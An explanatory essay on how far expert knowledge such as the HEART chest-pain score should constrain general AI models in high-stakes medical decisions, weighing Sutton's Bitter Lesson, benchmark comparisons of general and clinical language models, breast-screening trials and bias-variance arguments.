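# When expert knowledge should constrain general AI models in high-stakes decisions

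## What it means for expert knowledge to constrain a model

An AI system can learn to make a decision almost entirely from recorded examples. Its designers can also fix parts of the decision beforehand, using what practitioners and scientists in the field already know, such as a risk score, a law of physics, a traffic rule or the highest safe dose of a drug. This built-in knowledge is called *expert structure*, and it can take the form of chosen inputs, equations, categories, scores, rules or limits. Developers train a *general model*, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, on broad data for many tasks and build in very little expert structure. Anyone who uses a general model for a serious decision has to settle how far it may depart from what the field has already tested.

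An emergency department must decide whether to send home a patient with chest pain. About one in five of these patients has a heart attack or another acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and needs treatment at once. Most of the others have nothing dangerous. Sending the wrong patient home may cause a death, but admitting everyone fills the department's beds and puts healthy people through tests that carry risks.

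### One patient, four ways of deciding

The oldest way is *clinical judgement*, in which a professional of any kind combines the evidence on a case in their head. Researchers often measure how well it works by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the doctor, or the model, rated a randomly chosen patient who turned out to have the syndrome as being at higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

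The evidence on how well doctors judge chest pain conflicts. A study by Kline and colleagues, reviewed in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*, put their unaided judgement at 0.64. But it excluded patients whose heart tracing already showed trouble or whom the doctor wanted to admit, so only the hard cases remained, and just 23 of the 840 patients had the syndrome. *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* reports a far better result for doctors' overall impression, which beat each of its components. At its most informative, that impression multiplied the odds of the syndrome by 29 or cut them to a hundredth, though many of the study's estimates were imprecise.

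The second way is a points score. The HEART score, which Dutch cardiologists introduced in 2008, adds up five items:

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History (the patient's account) | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| Electrocardiogram | Normal | Nonspecific disturbance | Significant shift of the ST segment, a sign of poor blood supply |
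| Age | 45 or under | Between 45 and 65 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors (smoking, diabetes and the like) | None known | One or two | Three or more, or known arterial disease |
| Troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) | Within the normal limit | One to three times the limit | Three times the limit or more |

A HEART score of 0 to 3 means discharge, 4 to 6 means observation in hospital, and 7 to 10 means prompt invasive treatment. HEART is a *mechanical rule*, a fully specified procedure that always turns the same data into the same conclusion. It still requires some judgement, because a doctor has to decide how suspicious the history sounds. *Evaluation of Providers' Assessment of Clinical History When Using the HEART Score*, a survey of Saudi hospitals, found that 43% of emergency practitioners and 33% of cardiologists rated the history too high when the patient was in marked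 distress.

*Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues) reports a trial of the score in nine Dutch hospitals, which switched to it one at a time in random order. Within six weeks, 2.0% of low scorers, 20.3% of middle scorers and 73.7% of high scorers had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, a procedure on the coronary arteries or death. Doctors could override the score's recommendation. They did so for 291 of the 715 low-risk patients, mostly by ordering further tests or keeping the patient longer, and gave no reason in over half of those cases.

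An override can be right. Suppose a 58-year-old smoker arrives with a moderately suspicious history, a normal ECG and normal troponin. He scores 3, low enough to be sent home. But his file mentions Marfan syndrome, an inherited condition that can make the aorta tear, and HEART has no item for it. This is a *broken-leg case*, one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule omits.

A third way is to give a general model the whole record, old letters included, and ask for a recommendation, so the model at least receives the note about Marfan syndrome. Used like this, it resembles an *end-to-end system*, which developers train as a whole to go from raw input to decision without hand-specified steps in between. A *pipeline* instead divides the work into stages with defined outputs that engineers can design and test separately. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes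 the same contrast in cars. The older design detects objects, predicts their movement, plans a path and then steers, while the newer one uses a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. Any stage of a pipeline may also contain a trained model.

In the fourth arrangement, the score binds the general model. The model reads the record and proposes what to do, a separate program adds up the five items, and no proposal to discharge goes through if the total is 4 or more. This is a *hard limit*, a condition the system's output must meet regardless of what the model proposes. The limit only blocks discharges, so the model can still keep the man with Marfan syndrome in hospital despite his score of 3.

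Hospitals could also use the score more loosely. *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), the plan for the Dutch trial, distinguishes "assistive" use, where the doctor sees only the predicted risk, from "directive" use, where the doctor also gets a recommendation. The trial was directive, but the doctor still made the final decision, whereas a hard limit prevents a model from doing so.

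### Five places where structure can enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of methods for combining data with prior knowledge, divides the learning process into training data, the set of models that training could produce, the learning algorithm and the finished model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes how knowledge enters at each stage. General models need a slightly different list because they can also consult documents while in use. Of the five places below where knowledge can enter, architecture and output limits bind a model regardless of what it has learned. The training objective and reference material only influence it, and inputs bind it in one direction.

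1. Choice of inputs. A model that receives only the five HEART items cannot respond to a note about Marfan syndrome, so withholding information does constrain it (unless the same fact leaks in through something else, as a list of medicines may give away a diagnosis). Supplying information guarantees nothing, because training may leave the model giving it almost no weight.

2. Model architecture. Designers can build a network whose estimate of risk can never fall as troponin rises, and no quantity of odd training cases will undo that. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, add a layer that makes a network's output satisfy linear conditions for every possible input, including in transformers, the architecture behind language models.

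3. Training objective. Developers can instead penalise the model during training whenever its estimate falls as troponin rises. The model then learns to avoid the penalty on the training cases, but as Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, point out, that does not guarantee that it will respect the condition in use.

4. Reference material. A hospital can put the HEART table or a national guideline in front of a language model and instruct it to comply. It may comply nearly always. It may also misapply the table or pass over it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, who turn experts' standards into automated graders, warn that a language model coordinating several steps can silently drop or distort intermediate results. They therefore leave steps that need no judgement, such as enforcing constraints, to ordinary code.

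5. Limits on the output. The model cannot get round a check that runs outside it, provided that every decision passes through the check. The check can still fail on bad data. The one low-risk patient who died in the Dutch trial had a recorded score of 3, but he or she was over 65 and had already had a stroke, which should have made it 4. A program blocking discharge at 4 would have let this patient through.

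### Three comparisons that people run together

Arguments about constraint draw on evidence from three different comparisons. The oldest is between an expert and a formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of them combines the same evidence better. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses the conditions Meehl attached: few possible outcomes, identical data for both sides, and a verdict based on average performance. Chest-pain studies seldom meet these conditions. Kline's 0.64 for doctors should not be compared with the 0.83 that HEART commonly achieves, because the patients and the information differed. The setting also affects the comparison. In urgent primary care, where a troponin result is often not readily available, *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* reports that simplified versions of the score are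 safe but less efficient than unaided judgement. One of those versions includes the doctor's own sense of alarm as an item, so the expert's judgement is part of the formula.

A separate question is whether a hand-built formula predicts better than a learned one. HEART's content came from expert opinion, while the older TIMI and GRACE scores are *statistical rules*, mechanical rules whose content comes from the recorded outcomes of past cases. In *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, Backus, Six and colleagues (2011), who include HEART's originators, report an AUROC of 0.90 for HEART, 0.83 for GRACE and 0.65 for TIMI. These figures are weak evidence for hand-building because the scores were designed for different tasks. TIMI and GRACE were developed on patients already known to have acute coronary syndrome, to predict what would happen to them next, whereas HEART had to rank everyone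 who came in with chest pain, many of them plainly well. Backus, Six and colleagues wanted a direct comparison within one study. According to Appelman and Doevendans (2022), in *Applying the HEART score is safe and saves*, a later statistical check of HEART's item weights matched the intuitive ones almost perfectly. If so, experts and data had arrived at nearly the same formula, which left little room for either method to outperform the other.

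A model can be specialised without being constrained by expert knowledge. *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open general-purpose language model trained further on chest-pain cases from four Chinese hospitals. Using only the patient's account, history and vital signs, the model reached an AUROC of 0.935 on 16,428 past cases, compared with 0.890 for a panel of 20 cardiologists and 0.875 for a long-superseded version of ChatGPT. The test cases came from the same four hospitals as the training data, which favours the specialised model. Its specialisation comes from training on more chest-pain cases, and hardly any of it is hand-built, so its success provides little evidence about whether anyone should constrain a model to follow HEART.

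A result in one comparison therefore does not settle the other two. Decades of formulas outperforming experts would not show that experts should write the formula. Likewise, if a general model outperformed a points score, that would not show that the model does worse when the score limits it.

### What high stakes change

In a high-stakes decision, one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose a missed cardiac event is M times as bad as a needless admission, and admitting the patient prevents the harm from the event. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected harm is p × M from discharge and 1 − p from admission, so discharge is better only when p is below 1/(1 + M). Poldervaart and colleagues cite miss rates of 1% or 2% as acceptable to clinicians. A department that discharges patients with risks of up to 2% is in effect treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a needless admission.

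A threshold like that needs accurate risk estimates, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee them because it measures only how well patients are ranked by risk. *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* (Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.83 among 2,133 patients who came to an Istanbul hospital outside office hours. Event rates from the earlier Dutch validation study would have predicted about 376 events in that group within six weeks, but there were 332.

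The cases that matter most are also rare. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin* (Wang, Chou et al., 2026) reports on 33,392 patients with low HEART scores, of whom 120 had a major event within 30 days. A model that sent all of them home would be right 99.6% of the time but miss all 120 patients who had an event.

Outcomes arrive late, and sometimes they depend on the decision itself. In the same cohort, 1.9% of the patients whom doctors admitted against the score had an event, compared with 0.26% of those who went home. The doctors' intuition may not explain the whole gap, because 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients were procedures to open or bypass an artery, and a patient already in hospital is more likely to get the tests that lead to one. Heart attacks were equally uncommon in both groups, but deaths were several times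 as frequent among the admitted, so the doctors had probably noticed something real. It is hard to say how much, since nobody observes what would have happened to an admitted patient at home. Hospital records can also miss events that another hospital treats, and a model trained on those records will count those patients as healthy.

Finally, the cases a model is used on can differ from those it was trained on, because they come from another hospital, an older population or a new machine. This is called *distribution shift*, and it affects expert structure as well. Laboratories now use troponin tests that detect levels 10 to 100 times lower than before. *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin* (Harris, Heier and colleagues, 2026) found that with such a test, the electrocardiogram and troponin alone ranked 1,014 patients as well as the full score did (0.883 against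 0.876). Appelman and Doevendans had concluded from earlier studies that the choice of troponin test hardly matters. The two findings are compatible, because a score can remain safe after three of its five items have stopped adding much. But the newer study had only 46 events, so it would be early to drop those items.

People disagree about how expert knowledge should constrain a general model. Some would let the model learn with few constraints, because they think hand-written knowledge eventually holds back a system that could have learned more from data. Others would build validated knowledge into the model, because data are scarcest in the rare cases where mistakes do the most harm. A third group would let the system learn what it can but restrict its actions to fixed limits it cannot override.

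## The case for letting general models learn with few constraints

People who would leave a general model largely unconstrained argue mainly from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly made progress by writing what they knew about a problem into a program, then were overtaken by others who wrote in much less and used far more computing power. If that pattern holds, a learning system will keep improving as data and computers do, while a hand-written rule will still reflect only what its writers understood and will eventually block a better decision than the one they had in mind.

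The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Supporters now add newer cases, such as weather models that learn from past weather and cars that steer with a single network.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases his argument on the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed during a project, which leaves adding human knowledge of the task as one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a period only slightly longer than the project, far more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others.

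He draws four observations from this history. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, and this "always helps in the short term". In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up two general methods: search, where a program works through huge numbers of possible continuations, and learning, where it adjusts itself to data or experience.

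Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. In Go, which followed about twenty years later, researchers had put great effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search. All of that effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in chess in 1997, because the Go programs played against themselves to learn how promising a position was. Sutton describes similar shifts in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, where learned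 networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton gives three reasons why expert knowledge that helps at first can get in the way later. Encoding it takes time away from scaling, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer make good use of extra computation. The first two are problems for a research group, not for a hospital that buys a finished model. The third would affect the hospital only if the knowledge were built into the model's training, because a separate program that checks the model's output does not change how the model learns. Sutton grants that using expert knowledge and scaling computation need not conflict, though he thinks they tend to in practice.

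Sutton also argues, more radically, that the world is endlessly complex, so developers should build in only the methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. Language models only partly fit this view. They scale with computation, as he recommends, but they learn largely from text that people wrote, including medical textbooks. A general model that treats Marfan syndrome as a warning sign in a patient with chest pain is using something doctors discovered, but no programmer wrote it in as a rule, so nothing forces the model to apply it. In medicine, then, both sides want expert knowledge in the system but disagree about whether training or a person should decide how much weight it gets.

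### What the essay does not claim

*The Bitter Lesson* is about where researchers should put their effort over decades, not which of two systems an emergency department should choose now. If anything, its concession that built-in knowledge helps in the short term favours the system with more of it. The essay also doesn't discuss the harm that errors can cause. A Go program can lose a million games to itself while it learns without hurting anyone.

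Games are also unusually easy to learn from. Each one ends with a definite result, and a program can play as many as its computers allow. In an emergency department, by contrast, outcome data arrive late and incomplete, and adding computing power does not increase the number of real cases to learn from.

The winning programs also relied on human knowledge. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), the engineers who built the machine that beat Kasparov, credit its success partly to a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Programmers had also fixed the legal moves in advance, so the machine could not move a rook diagonally however long it searched. Even the vision networks that Sutton praises keep one piece of structure, convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever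 it appears. This history is good evidence against telling a system how to play well, but much weaker evidence against telling it which moves are illegal.

### General models against clinical tools

The strongest recent support for this view in medicine comes from a study by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas. They released the first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026. The revised study compared two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

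All five are language models. The clinical tools add retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents, such as guidelines and journal articles, and includes them in the model's input before it answers.

The researchers used three tests. MedQA supplied 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench, which OpenAI developed, supplied 500 health prompts with marking schemes that physicians helped write. The third test used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's in-house version of GPT during routine care. Three of twelve US physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. This test also included Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results. The first two columns below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose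 AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File* (2026) that the journal published with the study.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (mean rating, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
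| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions in 500. The HealthBench gap is much larger, but AI models marked the answers. The physicians' ratings are the best evidence of the three, because the queries had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall. They agreed much less about individual answers (0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although most disagreements were by a single point.

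The general models showed no safety advantage. Physicians flagged harmful or invented content at statistically indistinguishable rates across the systems, though 100 queries are too few to reveal a danger that occurs once in several hundred. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians' optional notes cast doubt on that conclusion. In the notes on low-scoring answers, the researchers counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, against two to four for each general model.

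UpToDate's tool declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models declined 1% to 3%. Some of the tool's refusals may be intended, since it is meant to stay within vetted material. Whether those refusals are safer depends on where the doctor looks next.

### The dispute over the result

The journal's reviewers had objected that the first version was circular. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model marked the answers, and an OpenAI model came first. Both public benchmarks might also have been in the general models' training data. The researchers added the physician-rated queries, which the first version lacked, and replaced the single marker with a majority vote of three models from different companies. OpenEvidence's HealthBench score then fell from 74.3 to 62.6, apparently for the same answers, so the score depends heavily on the marking. One reviewer still thought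 it circular to use the competing models as judges, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their primary evidence.

Some differences in the testing remained. The researchers collected the clinical tools' answers to the public benchmarks in autumn 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026, which gave the general models several more months of development. They typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand because the companies offered no direct programming access, and they could not see what hidden instructions the websites added. They also left search on for the general models, so the comparison was partly between curated sources and the open web.

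Another reviewer suggested that the general models' lead might reflect the current pace of investment and could shrink if scaling slowed. The researchers agreed and called their results a snapshot. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because Sutton's argument assumes that computation will keep growing.

The companies criticized the study more strongly than the reviewers did. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had earlier refused the NYU group's request to use OpenEvidence to power a competing in-house product. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the group had disclosed its interests as required and stood by its results. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it because the researchers had released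 only examples of the real queries. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), the chief medical officer of UpToDate's parent company says that AI graders tend to reward "family resemblance".

Much of this criticism is fair, but OpenEvidence is badly placed to dismiss exam-style benchmarks. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that the company advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. In September 2026 it reported a perfect score on MedQA for a new model, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

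Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another research group. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence users. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly broke even, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points. The result warrants caution because the company supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

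Feng and colleagues also used HealthBench questions, and physicians again preferred OpenEvidence, which the AI markers in the NYU study had ranked near the bottom. That result is harder to attribute to the company's involvement. The two studies tested different versions of the systems, but the judging method and the source of the questions probably explain part of the reversal. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors had asked GPT short questions, whereas the later study's questions were far longer. In both studies, doctors had originally put the questions to the kind of system that came out ahead.

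A third study is more relevant to high-stakes decisions because it scores advice by the harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real requests for advice from generalist doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In the July 2026 version, as Palmer reports, the answers of four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools were also more consistent when irrelevant details of a case changed.

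The same study does offer some support for the unconstrained view. Physicians who worked with GPT-5.4 outperformed those without AI but scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out good advice GPT-5.4 had given them.

Triage results point the same way as the harm scores. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, was cautious in judging urgency. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. OpenAI objected that roughly 85% of those errors came from a single scenario and that the test had not let the model ask follow-up questions.

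These studies give a hospital no good reason to assume that a product is safer because it is sold as clinical, or that a general model is safer because it is larger. They are only indirect evidence about constraints, because retrieved documents influence a model's answers without restricting them. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a hard case. Yet UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes OpenEvidence errors, including a dangerously high dose. A fixed dose limit might have caught that error, but none of the three comparisons tested a system with one.

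None of them measured what happened to patients, either. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not surprised by the NYU result, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

### Breast screening, automated twice

Breast cancer screening comes closer to providing such evidence. Developers automated the same task first with mostly hand-designed software and then with learned software, and researchers followed the women screened. The first generation, computer-aided detection, spread through US clinics from the late 1990s. Engineers specified features that radiologists associate with cancer, such as clusters of bright specks and star-shaped masses, and the software marked them on the image for the radiologist to check. Some versions used a small trained classifier for the last step, but people had chosen its input features.

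Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted detection software. After adoption, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the share of cancers detected did not clearly improve. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied the software's effect after clinics had moved from film to digital images. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

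The second generation learned what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with a deep-learning system. The system gave each examination a risk score, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the system detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

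Extra detections can include harmless tumours, so the number of cancers that surface between screenings is a more telling measure. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but it met the trial's test for AI being no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms did not increase.

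This looks like Sutton's pattern, except that in his second step built-in knowledge always helps at first, and the hand-designed software did not help in ordinary US practice. The two generations of software also differed in more than how they acquired their knowledge. The newer one had better images and far more data, and its scores determined how many radiologists read each examination, whereas the older one mainly added marks for a single reader to consider. MASAI's organisers also constrained the newer system by fixing in advance which scores called for a second reader, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. The trial therefore supports letting a model learn what cancer looks like within a procedure that people designed.

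### Replies that accept the history

Someone can accept Sutton's history and still want expert structure in a particular decision, because expert knowledge can substitute for data that is hard to collect. Marfan syndrome affects roughly one person in 5,000. An emergency department that sees 10,000 patients with chest pain a year might see two who have it, and most years neither will have a torn aorta. No realistic amount of local data would teach a model how dangerous chest pain is in a patient with Marfan syndrome, but a cardiologist can write the warning in one line. Expert knowledge also substituted for data in the HEART score, whose weights were chosen by intuition and later supported by a statistical check. Where data will always be scarce, it matters little that the gains from built-in knowledge would eventually level off.

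Defenders of general models make a good point that a model can learn about Marfan syndrome from text, without data on patients who have it. But even with that fact available, the model may not use it every time, and textbooks seldom say how much it should raise the estimated risk for this hospital's patients.

The other reply is that better methods can take a long time to arrive. Twenty years passed between the breakthroughs in chess and Go, and nineteen between Fenton's study and the MASAI result on cancers found between screenings. A patient who arrives tonight can't wait that long, and a department loses nothing by relying on a validated score until a better learned system exists. Relying on the score becomes a disadvantage only when a better system is available and the department still won't let that system depart from the score.

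That moment may now come sooner than it did in chess or Go. Between February and June 2026, the models in these comparisons went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. This pace strengthens the case against rules that nobody revisits, but it also makes it harder to show that a new model should be given more freedom. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and a senior researcher on the NOHARM study, told Palmer that the technology moves faster than researchers can finish randomised trials. By the time a trial shows that a model is safe without a limit, the hospital will probably be using a different model.

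## The case for building validated knowledge in

The first argument for building expert knowledge into a general model is statistical. A hospital's records are a sample of past patients. They always include too few of the rarest cases, and future patients may differ. A cardiologist's rough estimate of a patient's risk can therefore improve on an estimate from the records alone, even when it is somewhat wrong. How much it helps depends on how many relevant records there are, how large the cardiologist's errors usually are, and how much future patients differ from past ones.

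### Bias and variance

Suppose a hospital collected records from many similar groups of patients and fit the same kind of model to each group's records. The models would give different risk estimates for the same type of patient. The *variance* is the average squared distance of those estimates from their mean, and the *bias* is the difference between that mean and the true risk. The expected squared error of an estimate is the squared bias plus the variance.

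A model that assumes risk rises in a straight line with troponin has few parameters, so a few hundred records are enough to estimate it with low variance. If the true relationship is curved, more records only bring the model closer to the best straight line, which is still wrong. A flexible network can fit the curve, but with few records it also fits coincidences, such as three young smokers having heart attacks in the same month.

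Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this trade-off to the neural networks of their day. They noted that with a limited training set, a model of the wrong form can beat a flexible one. They concluded that a machine cannot learn complex tasks unless its designers build carefully chosen biases into its architecture, and that faster hardware would not help because the limit was the number of training examples.

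"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" judged the networks of 1992 largely inadequate for hard problems of perception. That judgment no longer holds for their much larger descendants, which now read mammograms. But these networks learned from far more examples, and many vision networks kept convolution, a bias built in by design. The paper's mathematical argument still applies where examples are scarce, as they are for chest pain in patients with Marfan syndrome.

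### How much weight an expert's figure deserves

The trade-off becomes exact in a simple case. A hospital has two estimates of the same risk, one from an expert and one from the average of n recorded cases. If single outcomes have variance s², chance alone gives the recorded average an expected squared error of s²/n. Distribution shift adds a further error of typical size d. The expert's figure has a typical error of b. ("Typical" means the root of the mean square, taken over many such questions.)

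The hospital gives the expert's figure weight w and the data weight 1 − w. If the errors are independent and none of them leans consistently high or low, the expected squared error of the combination is

w²b² + (1 − w)²(s²/n + d²)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when wb² = (1 − w)(s²/n + d²). Solving for w gives

w = (s²/n + d²) / (s²/n + d² + b²)

For example, a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% chance has variance s² = 0.25, and an expert who is typically off by five percentage points has b = 0.05.

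| Recorded cases (n) | Best weight on the expert, no shift | Best weight on the expert, shift of d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

More data can replace expert knowledge only if the data describe the cases to come. When there is no shift, the expert's figure counts for as much as s²/b² recorded cases, here 100, so a large archive makes it nearly irrelevant. When there is a shift, the right weight on the expert never falls below d²/(d² + b²), here 0.8, however large the archive grows. A hospital that had 10,000 records, overlooked the shift and gave the expert a weight of 0.01 would typically be off by 9.9 points, compared with 4.5 under the right weight.

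Real shifts can be much smaller than ten points. In the Istanbul study of the HEART score, the event rate was about two points below what the Dutch figures predicted. With d = 0.02 and the same expert, the weight on the expert levels off at about 0.14. The expert's error matters just as much as the size of the shift. For an event with a 2% chance, s² is about 0.02, so an expert who is typically off by one point is as informative as about 200 cases, and one who is off by five points is as informative as about eight. Near the threshold for sending a chest-pain patient home, expert knowledge is therefore useful only if it is quite precise.

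Averaging the expert's and the model's predictions also helps less than the formula implies when the two share errors, as they will to some extent if a cardiologist learned from the same kind of patients as the model. The new conditions may make the expert less accurate too, so b has to be the expert's error on the new patients. A dose limit based on how the kidneys clear a drug will probably still hold at another hospital, but one doctor's sense of which patients look ill may not. The biggest problem is that nobody knows d beforehand, because the old records can't show a change that hasn't happened yet. A hospital can only guess d from how much accuracy earlier models lost when they were moved.

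Estimating the weights used to combine forecasts introduces error. Graham Elliott, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, describes a long-standing puzzle in which simple averages of several forecasts do surprisingly well against combinations whose weights are more precise in theory.

Moving an estimate part of the way towards an outside figure works in practice. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a three-year analysis of 82 US law schools that wanted to predict their students' results from college grades and admission test scores. The statistician Donald Rubin moved each school's own weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools. On new data, the adjusted weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average. The outside figure came from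 other schools' data rather than from an expert, but the reasoning is the same, since a steadier estimate was used to improve a noisy local one.

### Experts choose the inputs, and the weights hardly matter

Experts seldom supply a single number. More often they know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the likely outcome. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes examined how well that knowledge predicts outcomes by itself. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model *proper* if a statistician has chosen the weights that best fit recorded outcomes, and *improper* if the weights are set any other way, such as by intuition, by making them all equal, or by drawing them at random.

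His main example comes from his own department at the University of Oregon, which wanted to predict how its teachers would later rate 111 graduate students. The inputs were an entrance exam score, college grades and how selective the student's college had been. Dawes put the three on a common scale and added them, and the total correlated 0.48 with the ratings (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Weights fitted to all the students reached 0.54 on those same students, but weights fitted to half of them reached only 0.38 on the rest because of variance. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the teachers' later ratings, although that comparison included only 23 students.

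Dawes sets this beside other studies. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome.

| What people tried to predict | Cases and inputs | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
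| Later teacher ratings | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights clearly outperformed equal weights only in the study with 861 patients. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per input before they predict new cases better than equal weights do.

Equal weights do so well because changing the weights hardly changes the total. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, even though each formula doubles a different input. If X and Y themselves correlate at 0.5, as symptoms of one disease might, the correlation between the two totals rises to 0.93. In the terms used above, equal weights have some bias and no variance.

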